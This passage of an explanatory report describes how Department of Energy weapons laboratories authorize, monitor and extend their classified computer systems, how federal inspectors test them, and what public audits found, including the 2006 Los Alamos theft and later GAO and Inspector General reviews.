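The storage link would let users of the second cluster reach files they could not reach before, and a weakness in either cluster could expose the data of both. The official decides that the link needs a complete reauthorization, so the laboratory drops it for now and goes ahead with the nodes.

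This result is sensible, but the laboratory could use the same approach to avoid a new authorization. It could replace another 500 compute nodes in 2030 and the last 500 in 2031, each time with limited tests, until none of the nodes the official approved in 2027 remained. The official can guard against this by comparing each proposal with the original package as well as with the previous year's machine.

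### Monitoring, repairs and yearly tests

Between authorization decisions, the laboratory has to show that the controls still work. DOE's chief information security officer works with the sites to set criteria for how often they must check controls. The 2007 manual specifically required audit records to be reviewed at least weekly and kept for at least a year. For the cluster, the security officer reviews the logs every week, and a team retests a third of the 400 controls each year, which covers all of them before the authority expires.

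DOE also requires a monitoring tool that reports to dashboards at the department and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian federal networks. An isolated classified cluster cannot send its data to these dashboards over the internet, and it is unclear how, or whether, the requirement applies to it.

The corrective action plan is the official's main means of following up on known weaknesses. The official approves it, and each division updates its register of cybersecurity risks every quarter. Weaknesses that a site cannot fix within 30 days, or that need significant resources, also go into a department-wide repository. So do unresolved findings from Enterprise Assessments, GAO and the Inspector General. This lets headquarters see problems that a field office has learned to live with. (It would also make a very useful document for a foreign intelligence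 service.)

By October 2028, the laboratory has completed seven of the nine repairs in the cluster's plan, including the two that were conditions of the authorization. An eighth is on schedule, and the ninth depends on a patch that the vendor promised for June but has not delivered. The official can allow more time, accept the risk, restrict the system or withdraw its authority to operate. Allowing more time is the easiest option and often the correct one, since the laboratory can't write the vendor's software. But an official who moves the same date a third time has in effect accepted the risk, and it would be more honest to put that in writing.

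Every system must have a contingency plan for restoring service after a failure and an incident response plan for dealing with an attack or a leak. The Department of Energy requires yearly tests of both. The incident response test must also cover the procedures for detecting attacks, and the contractor must test its recovery procedures again after a major change.

In September 2028, the laboratory practices restoring the cluster from backup. The contingency plan allows three days, but the work takes nine. Nobody had timed how long it takes to copy so much data from tape. Because the cluster has a low availability rating, the official can accept nine days, so the laboratory corrects the plan. If the cluster had become the only machine able to finish an urgent assessment of the arsenal, the nine-day recovery would have been a serious weakness, and the laboratory would have added it to the corrective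 action plan.

### Expiry and extensions

An authority that is about to expire normally leads to a new package and a new decision. The laboratory may instead ask for an extension of up to 365 days, but only for one of seven reasons:

- it is moving the system to ongoing authorization
- it is planning to dispose of the system
- it is merging the system into another that has authority to operate
- it is moving the system to a cloud service that has authority to operate
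- the government is putting the system's contract out to competition again
- it is completing an upgrade or replacement of major infrastructure
- contract issues have delayed the system's security assessment

Under ongoing authorization, the official relies on continuous monitoring and reviews the risk as results come in, without waiting for a fixed expiry date. Before the laboratory submits a request for a merger or a move to the cloud, the official must approve the scope in consultation with the chief information security officer of the division or site.

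A laboratory can't get an extension for such common reasons as busy testers or unfinished repairs, and a late assessment qualifies only if contract issues caused the delay. Most of the listed reasons apply to systems that are about to move, change or be retired, so a full assessment now would soon be out of date.

I am less convinced by the second reason. A computer awaiting disposal still holds the same secrets as it did in its first year, but it is likely to be old, and the laboratory has little incentive to pay for repairs.

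The laboratory must keep the security plan, contingency plan and corrective action plan up to date throughout the extension. But with a three-year authority and a full extension, four years could pass between complete assessments. The yearly retests make this gap less worrying for the controls they cover, but they don't replace a new assessment of the whole system.

The cluster's authority expires on October 31, 2030. That summer, the laboratory is replacing all 60 storage servers and expects to finish in April 2031. The official grants an extension because testing the old servers in the autumn would waste effort and the replacement counts as major infrastructure. The extension can last until October 31, 2031. The laboratory plans to test the whole system in the summer of 2031 and submit a new package in September that includes the shared storage link it gave up in 2029.

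If the new servers arrive eight months late, the plan fails. DOE requires the laboratory to complete the work that justified an extension before the extension ends, which seems to rule out a second extension for the same upgrade. By the end of October 2031, the laboratory would have to obtain a new authority to operate the cluster with its old storage, or switch the cluster off.

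## How inspectors examine a laboratory

Everyone who tested the imaginary cluster worked for the contractor that built it. At a real weapons laboratory, federal inspectors also check the contractor's work, and some of them test the computers by attacking them. Much of this checking stems from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 act. FISMA requires agencies to test their security controls and undergo an independent evaluation every year.

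| Who checks | Legal basis | Reports to | Method | How often | Power over repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory contractor | FISMA and DOE rules in the contract | Its own managers and the field office | Document reviews, tests of controls, automated scans | At least yearly | Can order its own staff to make them |
| Field office | DOE's oversight rules | NNSA | Surveys and daily oversight | Surveys roughly yearly in 2008 | The authorizing official can restrict or stop a system |
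| Enterprise Assessments | DOE Order 227.1A and FISMA | Secretary of Energy | Interviews, documents, simulated attacks | Every few years at each laboratory | Weaknesses go into a corrective action plan, but the laboratory chooses the repair |
| Inspector General | Inspector General Act and FISMA | Secretary and Congress | Documents, tests of controls, scans of unclassified systems | Yearly for unclassified systems, occasionally for classified ones | Can only recommend |
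| GAO | Requests from Congress | Congress | Documents, interviews, its own vulnerability tests | On request | Can only recommend |

### Self-assessment and the field office

The contractor checks its computers more often than anyone else does. In 2009, GAO noted that Los Alamos tested the controls in its security plans every year and ran automated tests continuously. GAO's own tests still found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory had missed, partly because it based its tests on security plans that didn't cover some of the weak technical controls.

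The people who test a system may also lack independence. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Certification and Accreditation of the Department's National Security Information Systems* (2008) reported weak self-assessments at four of six sites. Some were late, and in some the people who tested the controls were not separate enough from those who had put them in place.

The field office conducts surveys in addition to its daily oversight. An approving official at one site told the 2008 auditors that he had been unable to conduct effective surveys "in the past year" for lack of resources, which suggests that surveys were supposed to happen about once a year. In its 2024 order, the Department of Energy calls for "graded oversight", which depends on risk and on how well the contractor has managed it in the past, so a contractor with a good record can expect less attention from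 federal staff.

NNSA's headquarters also has an inspection team. Its inspections did little good at two of the sites in the 2008 audit because NNSA had not told those sites the results of its assessments of their classified cybersecurity.

### Independence and power

The authorizing official is the only reviewer outside the contractor who can directly stop a computer from operating, but is also under pressure to keep the work going. Enterprise Assessments, the Inspector General and GAO are more independent but have less power over any particular machine.

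Enterprise Assessments does its cybersecurity work through its Office of Cyber Assessments. According to the Department of Energy's *Assessment Process Guide* (2025), the office is not responsible for the operations, budgets or policies of the programs it inspects. It sometimes borrows experts from DOE sites, but they may not inspect their own site, and contractor employees may not inspect any site their employer or its parent organization runs.

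The office doesn't tell a laboratory which tools to buy or how to fix a weakness, partly to protect its own independence. An inspector who chose the repair would be judging their own decision on the next visit. The drawback is that the repair depends on someone outside the office wanting it done.

In its 2025 report *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General said that managers at two sites had rejected four of its recommendations. The auditors kept the recommendations open, replying that their test results supported them. Three sites asked the auditors not to retest old weaknesses because the repairs were unfinished, and the auditors left those findings open as well.

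A stronger remedy exists higher up, since the Secretary of Energy can order repairs, as at Los Alamos in 2007.

### Who evaluates the classified systems

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General publishes a yearly FISMA evaluation that covers only the department's unclassified program. For fiscal year 2024, the auditors tested controls at 29 locations, some of them under NNSA. They scanned for vulnerabilities and checked whether sites had fixed earlier weaknesses. They also used results from six locations where inspectors had applied the government's standard measures, which grade each part of a security program on a five-level scale and count the fourth level as effective.

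Readers looking for DOE's annual cybersecurity evaluation will probably find this document first, but it is not evidence about the computers that simulate warheads, even where it covers the same laboratories.

The Office of Cyber Assessments evaluates the laboratories' classified systems. The Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Assessments Program Plan* (2025) assigns it the yearly FISMA evaluation of national security systems and intelligence systems. A predecessor office also evaluated classified programs every year, according to the department's archived description of it, *Office of Cyber Security Evaluations*.

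The office publishes the titles of its reports but not the text or a summary of the results. The list in the Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Assessments* runs from January 2011 to September 2024. It includes evaluations of the security program for national security systems for each year from 2014 through 2017, but none from later years. The department still counts the national security systems metrics among the roughly 20 reports the office produces annually. The office's program plan and process guide, both from 2025, explain its methods but contain no findings about any laboratory.

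In July 2017, almost eleven years after the September 2006 evaluation, the Department of Energy (2017) sent its final response to a freedom-of-information request for it.

As a result, Congress and the public regularly receive an independent account of the less sensitive systems, while an office inside the department reports on the classified systems, and its reports stay mostly within the government. The Inspector General, however, receives copies of all the office's assessment reports, so at least one person who sees the classified results also answers to Congress.

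By August 2025, the Inspector General's office apparently had no permanent head. The assistant inspector general for management signed that month's report as the official "Performing the Duties of the Inspector General". She thanked the sites for their cooperation and did not mention any loss of staff or access. A temporary head can order the same audits as a permanent one, but may find it harder to press a reluctant department. The evaluation behind the report ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so it is weak evidence about how the office works now.

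### How Enterprise Assessments tests a classified network

Suppose the Office of Cyber Assessments will examine the classified program at the imaginary cluster's laboratory in June 2029. The laboratory learns of the visit in October 2028, when the office sends out its schedule for the next calendar year. Detailed planning starts in February 2029, about 120 days before the visit. A threat specialist studies who might attack the laboratory and how, and the team asks for documents and agrees on the rules of the test.

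The laboratory has eight months to prepare. It can install overdue patches and correct its inventory, which improves security but makes the test less informative about an ordinary week.

The laboratory also helps decide what the team tests. It must tell the team about critical systems that are being upgraded or that the team should otherwise leave alone, and the federal team leader may then exclude them. In June 2029, the laboratory is replacing 500 of the cluster's 1,500 compute nodes, so it asks to exclude the whole cluster. The leader agrees to exclude only the new nodes. If the leader had excluded the whole cluster, the office could have issued a report on the laboratory's classified program under the same title without anyone having attacked its most important machine.

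During the visit, one group interviews staff and reads documents while another tests the computers. An isolated network has no internet-facing machines to attack, so the testers work from inside. They often use a computer and an account that the site provides, which lets them act as a malicious employee or as an outsider who has taken over an employee's machine.

On the cluster, a tester might receive the account of a scientist on one project. The tester then tries to open another project's files, gain an administrator's privileges, or use ordinary software in unintended ways. The team also checks whether the laboratory's staff notice. This test suits a place like Los Alamos, where people with legitimate access caused some of the worst known security lapses.

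The testers may exploit a weakness to show what an attacker could do with it, and may depart from their original targets if they find something unexpected. But they must stop if they disrupt a system or find a vulnerability that poses a significant risk. The laboratory's managers can also have the test suspended for legitimate safety, security or operational reasons. No data may leave the site without approval from the authorizing official or a designated representative.

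Some of these precautions change what the test measures. The office tells DOE's and NNSA's incident response centers when it will be testing so that they don't mistake the test for a real attack, so the test is a poor measure of how they would react to a surprise. Sites also relax some controls to let testers work, and the team has to allow for that when it judges how serious a weakness is.

The team discusses its results with the laboratory nearly every day and sorts them into three main groups:

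- deficiencies, where the laboratory does not properly meet a requirement
- findings, which are deficiencies serious enough to harm national security, safety or DOE's work if nobody corrects them
- opportunities for improvement, which the laboratory is free to ignore

About five weeks after the visit, the laboratory receives a draft and has five working days to point out factual errors. It cannot use this review to remove an unfavorable conclusion or to add repairs made since the visit. The team should have a final report ready for the director of Enterprise Assessments within 60 days of the visit, and the Secretary's office receives a briefing some weeks later.

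Within 15 days of distributing the report, the team deletes its technical data and most of its supporting documents. This makes sense for files that describe how to break into a weapons laboratory, but a later auditor who doubted a conclusion would have to rely on the report, the few records the office keeps, and any test data the laboratory received and saved.

### Unannounced tests

The office also tests some sites without warning. According to the Department of Energy's *Cyber Assessments*, a "red team" of experts acts as an adversary in these tests. Only a few people know in advance, including a group of the site's managers called the white cell, who must keep the test secret from their staff. A test can take months or several years.

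A red team can attack through the internet, through a site's wireless network, or from a device placed inside the site. With the white cell's help, it can also pose as a malicious insider. The office must have an approved plan and coordinate with DOE's lawyers before it begins, and the white cell can put systems off limits.

On an isolated classified network, the red team would need an account or a device already inside a guarded building. The white cell would have to arrange this without alerting the guards, the security officer or the administrators. That is difficult, but it would test whether the staff notice an intruder they are not expecting, which an announced visit can't do.

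It is unclear whether the office does this on weapons networks. The Department of Energy lets it conduct announced and unannounced assessments of classified programs, and says it may use internal tests on classified systems. Only three titles on the public list contain the word "unannounced", and none concerns a weapons laboratory. They cover Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Bonneville Power Administration in 2015, and the Western Area Power Administration in 2019. The titles don't show whether the tests reached classified systems. The office could also have tested a weapons laboratory in secret and left the title off the list.

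### How often the inspectors come

The Office of Cyber Assessments conducts about 15 to 18 assessments a year. It has to spread them over the whole department, which includes civilian laboratories, cleanup sites and agencies that sell electricity.

Its visits to a weapons laboratory are therefore years apart. The Department of Energy lists titles for Livermore's classified program from August 2011, July 2014, January 2017, June 2020 and June 2024, at intervals of two and a half to four years. The most recent Los Alamos title that mentions the classified program is from July 2022.

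The list shows an assessment of Sandia in February 2020 and no other through September 2024. A classified system there could have received a standard three-year authority to operate in March 2020, and that authority could have expired without a visit from these inspectors. The office may have examined Sandia's systems in other ways, such as through its yearly FISMA evaluation, but the titles don't show whether it did.

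GAO does not visit the laboratories on a regular schedule, and it audited the Los Alamos classified network after the security lapses there. Its public reports therefore probably contain the most evidence about laboratories that have already had trouble. A laboratory that GAO has not audited may be better run or may just have attracted less attention.

### What a reader can conclude from an audit

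In 2008, the Inspector General's auditors reviewed the security plans of 65 classified systems at six sites. They chose the plans by judgment rather than at random. This is a reasonable way to look for problems, because auditors can concentrate on systems that seem important or risky, but it doesn't let a reader estimate how common the problems are.

The auditors found contingency plans for 19 of the 65 systems, or 29%. If they had picked the systems at random from all of DOE's classified systems, the margin of error at 95% confidence would have been roughly

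1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 65) ≈ 0.11,

and a reader could have estimated that between 18% and 40% of all the systems had plans. A sample chosen by judgment has no such margin. The true share could be well outside that range, and since the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General did not publish its reasons for choosing these systems, a reader can't even tell in which direction the sample leans. The audit does establish that 46 particular systems had no contingency plan, which is enough to prove that the problem was real.

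The auditors also relied mainly on documents and interviews. They visited five of the six sites and obtained information from the sixth remotely. They did not describe any simulated attacks like those Enterprise Assessments carries out, so it was easier for them to show that a plan was incomplete than to show that an intruder could get in.

The auditors withheld the names of the six sites for security reasons. Three of the sites belonged to NNSA, which has production plants and other sites as well as laboratories. At least one of the three must have been a weapons laboratory, because the auditors praised an unnamed "NNSA laboratory" for having contingency plans for all the systems they reviewed there. Without the names, readers cannot safely attribute a particular weakness to Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia.

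GAO's 2009 audit is stronger evidence about one laboratory, because GAO named the laboratory and attacked the systems itself. But it tested only five systems, chosen because they were critical to the nuclear weapons work. The laboratory may have protected these systems better than the rest of the network, or they may have been harder to protect because they were more complicated, and five systems are too few to show which.

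The date of the testing also matters more than the publication date. GAO did its work between November 2008 and July 2009 and published the results in October. NNSA wanted the report to reflect improvements at the laboratory, but GAO declined because it had not tested the reported repairs. This was the right decision for an auditor, but it leaves readers without independent evidence of whether the repairs worked.

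GAO made 14 recommendations in its public report and another 21 in a classified one, GAO-09-745C, of July 2009. The public recommendations are probably the less alarming ones. The public report describes weaknesses in passwords, access rights, encryption, monitoring and software settings, but not which of these an insider could most easily have used to steal a weapon design.

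## What audits found in classified systems

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos searched the home of a person who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor. During what GAO describes as a drug-related investigation, they found a flash drive with images of apparently classified documents and several hundred pages with classified markings. The Secretary of Energy asked the Inspector General to find out how well the department and its contractors had protected this material.

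The DOE Office of Inspector General interviewed more than 80 people for its "Special Inquiry," *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2006), which it finished in November. The public copy has many redactions but is still fairly clear about which controls were missing.

### How classified files left Los Alamos

The employee had done most of the work on a project to scan classified documents into an archive that weapons researchers could search. The project ran from September 2005 to August 2006 in a vault-type room, a secured room that held classified computers in racks. The laboratory had 139 such rooms.

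The computers had USB and FireWire ports through which a user could copy files to a portable drive, and nobody had disabled or secured them. After a leak in 1999, the Energy Secretary had ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make this kind of copying physically impossible, but neither DOE nor NNSA put the order into its written cybersecurity policy. Some offices at the laboratory covered their ports with tamper-evident tape or blocked them with software, while others did nothing.

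In the spring of 2006, laboratory staff in a computer discussion group exchanged emails about the danger, and one pointed out how easily somebody could attach a storage device and copy files to it. NNSA's field office received copies. After the police search, the laboratory found usable ports in many of its more than 2,700 classified work areas.

Locked racks would also have kept the employee away from the ports. The laboratory had bought racks with locks after an earlier security incident, but later decided that racks inside vaults didn't need locking. The vault could protect the racks from intruders, but the employee was allowed inside. Laboratory officials told the auditors that locked racks could have prevented the download.

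Neither measure would have stopped the printing. The employee's job was to scan and index, but the usual practice was to give every user access to the room's classified high-speed printer. The room was so noisy that co-workers could not hear the printer running. The system security plan also omitted the printer, so no federal official had considered what somebody might do with it.

The subcontractor's three scanners were also missing from the plan. Its task order required it to supply scanners, but the plan allowed only government-owned equipment on the classified network. Apparently, the people who wrote the two documents had not compared them. Officials also disagreed about which devices a plan should list. One laboratory official had told security officers to include peripherals only if they cost enough to count as accountable property, a rule that could leave out inexpensive devices capable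 of copying secrets.

The auditors also blamed a lack of separation of duties. One person was both system administrator and security officer for the room, and could override its safeguards and approve the result. The laboratory tried to count how many others were in this position. About 80% of its organizations replied, and 62% of the people they identified could have been supervising their own work. One laboratory official believed that the rules did not require separation and that there was no money for it.

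Officials had several chances to notice this. One who was supposed to supervise the alternate security officers was responsible for a network covering 22 square miles, had delegated almost all of the work, and did not know the scanning project existed. Other administrators tested the room's security plan in June 2006, while the scanning was under way, and missed the unlisted equipment.

Federal staff had even less opportunity to notice, because the field office had the equivalent of only 1.5 full-time employees to review contractor systems. They read security plans and authorized systems but had no time to visit the rooms. DOE's independent inspectors normally examined the classified systems every two years but had not for about four. By coincidence, they began an inspection at about the time the police made their discovery.

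The Inspector General thought the root cause was the employee's decision to break the rules. That is probably true of this theft, but it doesn't excuse the missing controls, which are meant to stop people with clearances who choose to ignore their training.

The extent of the damage from the theft is unclear. In a statement of November 3, 2006, the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2006) said that most of the material had the lowest level of classification and was 20 to 30 years old, and that none of it was Top Secret or among the most sensitive weapons information. The laboratory had an obvious interest in saying so, but its claims were specific enough for federal investigators to check. The Inspector General doubted that anyone would ever fully establish how far the material had spread.

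### The same weaknesses at other sites

Between October 2007 and May 2008, the Inspector General's auditors looked for similar problems elsewhere by reviewing 65 security plans at six sites. They published the results in August 2008. The numbers apply only to those plans, but each fault the auditors found undermines a different part of the authorizing official's decision.

The Department of Energy prohibited a system's security officer from also having administrator access. Its Office of Inspector General found that the officer had such access on 31 of the 56 systems for which it reported this figure. Officials at two NNSA sites said many systems outside the sample had the same problem.

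A security officer with administrator access could open a port, copy files through it, delete the record, and then tell the authorizing official that the port had never been opened. Officials at one civilian science site acknowledged that the lack of separation between the two roles made several other controls ineffective, including the protection of USB ports on classified machines.

At one NNSA site, the authorizing official had approved a master plan but only one of its 23 sub-plans. The official relied on contractor staff to certify the other 22, which covered systems as varied as supercomputers, classified networks, and single computers for moving files between classified and unclassified systems.

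A master plan suits machines that are nearly alike, but knowing a supercomputer's residual risk is almost no help in judging that of a transfer machine, which carries files across the barrier that protects the other systems. For those 22 sub-plans, the contractor had in effect accepted the risk of its own systems, although the federal signature on the master plan made it appear that the government had done so.

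Another system at an NNSA site contained ten servers that its security plan did not mention. The servers were outside the approved boundary, so nobody had accepted the risk of running them. An assessor working from the plan would have had no reason to test them, and an administrator could not have used it to distinguish an unauthorized server from these ten. Plans at other sites left out scanners, printers and a camera.

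One NNSA site let users choose their own passwords without checking their strength, although DOE required computer-generated passwords. The site's officials left this out of their security plans because they did not consider it a risk. They may have had a good argument, since people tend to write down passwords they cannot remember, but they never presented it to the authorizing official, whose job was to judge it.

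Only 19 of the 65 systems (29%) had contingency plans, although DOE and NNSA had required at least 80% of systems to have a documented and tested plan by July 2005. The systems without plans included classified networks with hundreds of users. Many of these systems either did not require backups or kept them in the same building as the original data, sometimes in the same room, where one fire could destroy both. An official who authorizes such a system accepts the risk of losing it without knowing how long recovery would take or whether it is possible.

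Sites could also authorize systems under outdated rules. DOE issued new requirements for classified systems in March 2007 and told sites to implement them by July, but NNSA had not updated its own plan when the auditors visited. One NNSA site had reauthorized 18 systems without separation of duties or two-factor login, and officials there intended to wait until the next reauthorization, up to three years later, to add them. Another had authorized 10 networks and nearly 300 workstations without applying the new requirements. All of these systems had recent approvals, so the problem would not have been apparent from the approval dates alone.

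### What GAO found on the Los Alamos network

Los Alamos reauthorized all its classified systems during 2008 to comply with the Secretary's 2007 order. GAO tested systems there from November 2008 to July 2009, so the weaknesses it found were in systems whose safeguards the laboratory had just reviewed.

GAO tested five systems and found weaknesses in five areas:

| Area | What GAO found | Why it matters |
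|---|---|---|
| Identifying users | The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely | An insider could guess a colleague's password and act under that person's name |
| Access rights | Users had more access than their jobs required, and systems ran unnecessary services | Users could open weapon data they had no need to know |
| Encryption | The laboratory did not always follow NNSA's policy | People without permission could read or misuse data |
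| Monitoring | The laboratory recorded logins but missed some other events | An intrusion could go unnoticed, or leave too little evidence to investigate |
| Software settings | The laboratory had not dealt with certain known vulnerabilities | An attacker could use them to reach data |

These weaknesses are worse in combination. Someone who guesses the password of a colleague with too much access gains all of that access, and the incomplete records may lead investigators to the wrong person.

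The laboratory also did not mark the classification level of individual documents on the network or inventory them, so it did not know how many classified documents the network held or what types they were. GAO warned that this would make misuse harder to detect and investigate.

This problem had grown partly because the laboratory had been moving more and more information from disks and other removable media onto its network. All its best-known security incidents had involved removable media, and the move was sensible because it left fewer disks to lose. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create a gap in an inventory as a missing disk does. Without an inventory and good records of who opened which files, the laboratory might never learn that a copy existed.

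The laboratory's own testers had found 104 weaknesses in the five systems, and the laboratory had not yet written corrective action plans for any of them. A field office official said the laboratory was working on the plans. Without them, the authorizing official had a list of weaknesses but no dates for fixing them and no one responsible for doing so.

The list also omitted many vulnerabilities that GAO found but the laboratory's testers had missed. The laboratory had not run comprehensive vulnerability scans of the network. An official reading its results could not have known how many more problems existed.

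The risk assessments were also incomplete. According to four of the five security plans, nobody had evaluated all known threats and vulnerabilities. The fifth did not use the laboratory's latest method and had no evidence of the threat analysis that DOE required. Disclosing the gap in the four plans was commendable, but an authorizing official who accepts such a plan does not know how large a risk they are accepting.

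GAO also checked the training records of 176 people with special privileges on the five systems, including administrators and security officers. All had taken the yearly awareness course that every user of a classified computer takes. But the laboratory did not require specialized training for administrators, who had the most power to cause an accident or hide a theft.

Only one of the five systems had a complete, recently tested contingency plan. The other four had no provision for testing their plans. One of those four plans covered all the right topics but was a template with no specific information about the classified network.

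GAO attributed many of these weaknesses to the way the laboratory divided responsibility. Each operating division secured its own systems on the network in its own way, and the central cybersecurity office could not make the divisions follow laboratory policy. DOE's independent inspectors had made a similar criticism in 2008. This arrangement suits a research laboratory because divisions understand their own machines better than a central office does, but it works poorly on a shared network, where an intruder can use one division's weak security to reach another division's data.

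GAO acknowledged that the laboratory had taken steps to isolate the network from outside access, but concluded that a "knowledgeable insider" could still exploit the weaknesses. Isolation does not protect against people with accounts, who already have the building access and login that an outsider would have to steal. GAO's public report does not describe anyone using these weaknesses to take data.

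### A shortcut in reauthorization

The Inspector General returned to Los Alamos in January 2012. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Los Alamos National Laboratory's Cyber Security Program* (2013) describes a detailed review of seven national security systems and one unclassified system. Felicia Jones, a spokeswoman for the Inspector General, told Global Security Newswire that the vulnerabilities affected systems that processed classified data, but would not say whether those systems were part of nuclear weapons work.

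By then, the auditors confirmed, the laboratory had corrected two of the main failings of 2006 by removing or disabling data ports on classified machines and separating the duties of its security staff. The most serious new problem was in how the laboratory renewed its systems' authority to operate.

For moderate-risk systems without significant changes, the laboratory used a "rapid reaccreditation" process. The auditors reviewed three of these systems, including two national security systems. NIST required the laboratory to test at least 263 controls and additions to controls for a system at this level, and NNSA wanted every control tested at least once every three years. The field office allowed the laboratory to test only 41, or about 16%. The controls it did not fully test included account management, cryptography and incident response.

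It would be reasonable to test a little less on a system that hasn't changed. But even on an unchanged system, people leave, accounts accumulate and attackers learn new methods. Suppose that five of the 263 required controls have stopped working. If the laboratory had chosen its 41 controls at random, the chance of missing all five would have been

(222/263) × (221/262) × (220/261) × (219/260) × (218/259) ≈ 0.43.

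Testing a well-chosen set of important controls would do better than testing a random set. The laboratory did not choose at random, but the auditors found that it had tested only just over half of the controls on a widely used list of the most important ones.

An NNSA headquarters official disagreed with the process, but the authorizing official at the field office had approved it. The authorizing official, who was responsible for judging the risk, had thus agreed to see much less of the evidence about it. Field office staff defended the decision as risk management, but shortcomings in the risk assessments weakened that defense.

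In 2008, the laboratory relied on a software tool that examined each threat separately. After an outside evaluation found flaws in the tool's method, the laboratory stopped using it but carried its old assessments into the new authorizations. The 2006 theft shows what such a tool could overlook. An open port or an unlocked rack may seem tolerable if the other weakness is absent.

Some of the tests that the laboratory did perform were useless. For a control meant to stop users from connecting removable media, the testers recorded that the system did not accept incoming email, and the security plan listed the control as passing. Six years earlier, somebody had taken classified files home from this laboratory on a flash drive. For another control, which required a set of policies and procedures, the recorded evidence was that the system's owner knew about the control.

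The auditors also scanned four of the national security systems and found 5 critical and 15 high-risk vulnerabilities, some of which the laboratory could have patched as early as 2008. The laboratory's policy was to block a system if a critical vulnerability wasn't fixed within 24 hours or a high-risk one within five days. Only one of the vulnerabilities had an approved exception. The policy may have been too strict to enforce on machines that scientists needed every day.

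The laboratory's scanning procedures did not require its scanners to log in. A scan without a login shows roughly what someone on the network without an account could see, so it can miss weaknesses that only an account holder could exploit. The most likely attacker on an isolated network has an account, so the scans left out some of the most relevant results.

### An isolated system that lost its authorization

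The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Controls Over a Major National Nuclear Security Administration Information System* (2015) describes the most striking case of a failed authorization, which involved one system at an unnamed NNSA site. The auditors say the system was physically and logically isolated, including from the site's unclassified network, but they do not say whether it was classified.

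The auditors worried mostly about the system's availability and the integrity of its database, and they mentioned costly measures to "ensure continued security" if the system failed. These concerns would fit an alarm or access-control system better than a store of weapon designs, but that is a guess. The case is useful as evidence about isolated systems, whatever this one was used for.

NNSA's rules at the time let a contractor put a system into operation on its own authority if it judged all residual risks to be low. The contractor did so here, and the federal authorizing official did not validate that judgment first. The auditors considered this contrary to NIST's requirement that a federal official explicitly accept the risk before a system starts running.

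The contractor's judgment was wrong. Its risk assessment relied on safeguards that were ineffective, irrelevant to the threat, or nonexistent. For example, the assessment listed the vendor's default accounts as removed or given new passwords, but some were still in use with passwords that the site could not change. A contractor that wants to start using a system has a reason to find its risks low, and under this rule a low finding also exempted it from federal review.

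Three groups of staff were responsible for developing, approving and activating changes to the database, but members of each group had enough access to do all three. Managers said they had told staff not to make a change alone. The auditors found several cases in which the same person had written and activated a change.

The system's managers reviewed its activity logs, which included records of their own actions. After the auditors objected, the site said an administrator had begun daily reviews. The auditors found that these happened twice a week and that the administrator had full access to the system and could make changes without anyone noticing.

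The auditors also found lapses in routine maintenance. Almost half of the 116 user accounts had passwords older than the 180-day limit, and more than 30 of the passwords had not been changed in over a year. The latest scans had missed 28 of the system's components, or 42%. The auditors also found faults in the documentation or testing of 74% of the controls in the security plan.

Site officials told the auditors that the system's isolation made thorough continuous monitoring unnecessary. The Inspector General rejected that reasoning, as GAO had at Los Alamos six years earlier, because isolation does not protect against a user who already has full access or an administrator who makes an honest mistake.

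After receiving a draft of the audit, the authorizing official withdrew the system's authority to operate and ordered an in-depth review. This is rare public evidence that an official will use that power. NNSA described it as withdrawing authorization for "full operations", so the system may have kept running in a limited form. The field office had found errors in the security plan in December 2012 and ordered corrections, but it did not withdraw the authorization until outside auditors had examined the system.

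### How old the evidence is, and what has appeared since 2020

The detailed evidence on systems that certainly held classified information is old. GAO finished its tests in July 2009, and the newest results come from the Inspector General's audit of Los Alamos in 2012 and early 2013. DOE has since replaced its cybersecurity order twice, and the laboratories have probably replaced most of the computers, so citing these numbers as the current condition of any laboratory would be wrong.

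DOE's own inspectors have examined classified systems more recently, but the public can see only the titles of their reports. DOE also marked an earlier report as classified on an archived list of its security inspections. That report, on Los Alamos, dates from February 2007, four months after the police search.

The Inspector General has recently published little about classified computers at the laboratories. *Allegations of Management Concerns* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025) covers secure rooms for intelligence material at DOE headquarters. Even in a March letter about unclassified systems, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) withheld the status of all its findings.

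GAO has more recently examined NNSA's management practices. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*, GAO found that NNSA had fully implemented four of six basic practices for its traditional computer systems, which include those used to design weapons. NNSA and its contractors had not fully implemented a strategy for continuous monitoring, which the newer authorization process depends on. This finding does not show whether any particular classified computer had a weak password or an open port.

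The latest case comes from outside the three weapons laboratories. On October 16, 2026, NNSA proposed a $196,350 penalty against the operator of the Special Technologies Laboratory in California for mishandling classified information. The laboratory develops measurement technology that helps keep nuclear weapons reliable. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026) reports that one violation received the highest severity rating, which covers both actual harm and a high potential for harm to national security. The operator can contest the findings, and officials have not said what the information was or whether anyone saw it without permission.

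*Ядерный арсенал США под угрозой*, a summary of a New York Post story in the Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda, says that staff had processed classified information on computers not meant for it and that the problem came to light in March 2024. This is a weak source. If the account is correct, the information was on machines outside any authorization boundary for classified work, so the security plan for the laboratory's classified systems would not have protected it, however good the plan was.

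## What audits found in unclassified systems and across NNSA

The detailed public evidence on the laboratories' classified computers ends in early 2013. Newer evidence comes from the Inspector General's annual tests of DOE's unclassified systems and from a GAO review of cybersecurity management across NNSA. At a weapons laboratory, the same contractor runs both classified and unclassified systems, often under the same policies, so a weakness in one may point to a weakness in the other, depending on its cause.

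### The yearly evaluations

The newest results are for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a management letter from the DOE Office of Inspector General dated March 9, reports 33 findings, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. The auditors made 73 recommendations, and managers at two locations rejected nine of them. The accounting firm KPMG also found access controls in several DOE financial systems weak enough to count as a "significant deficiency" in the audit of the department's accounts.

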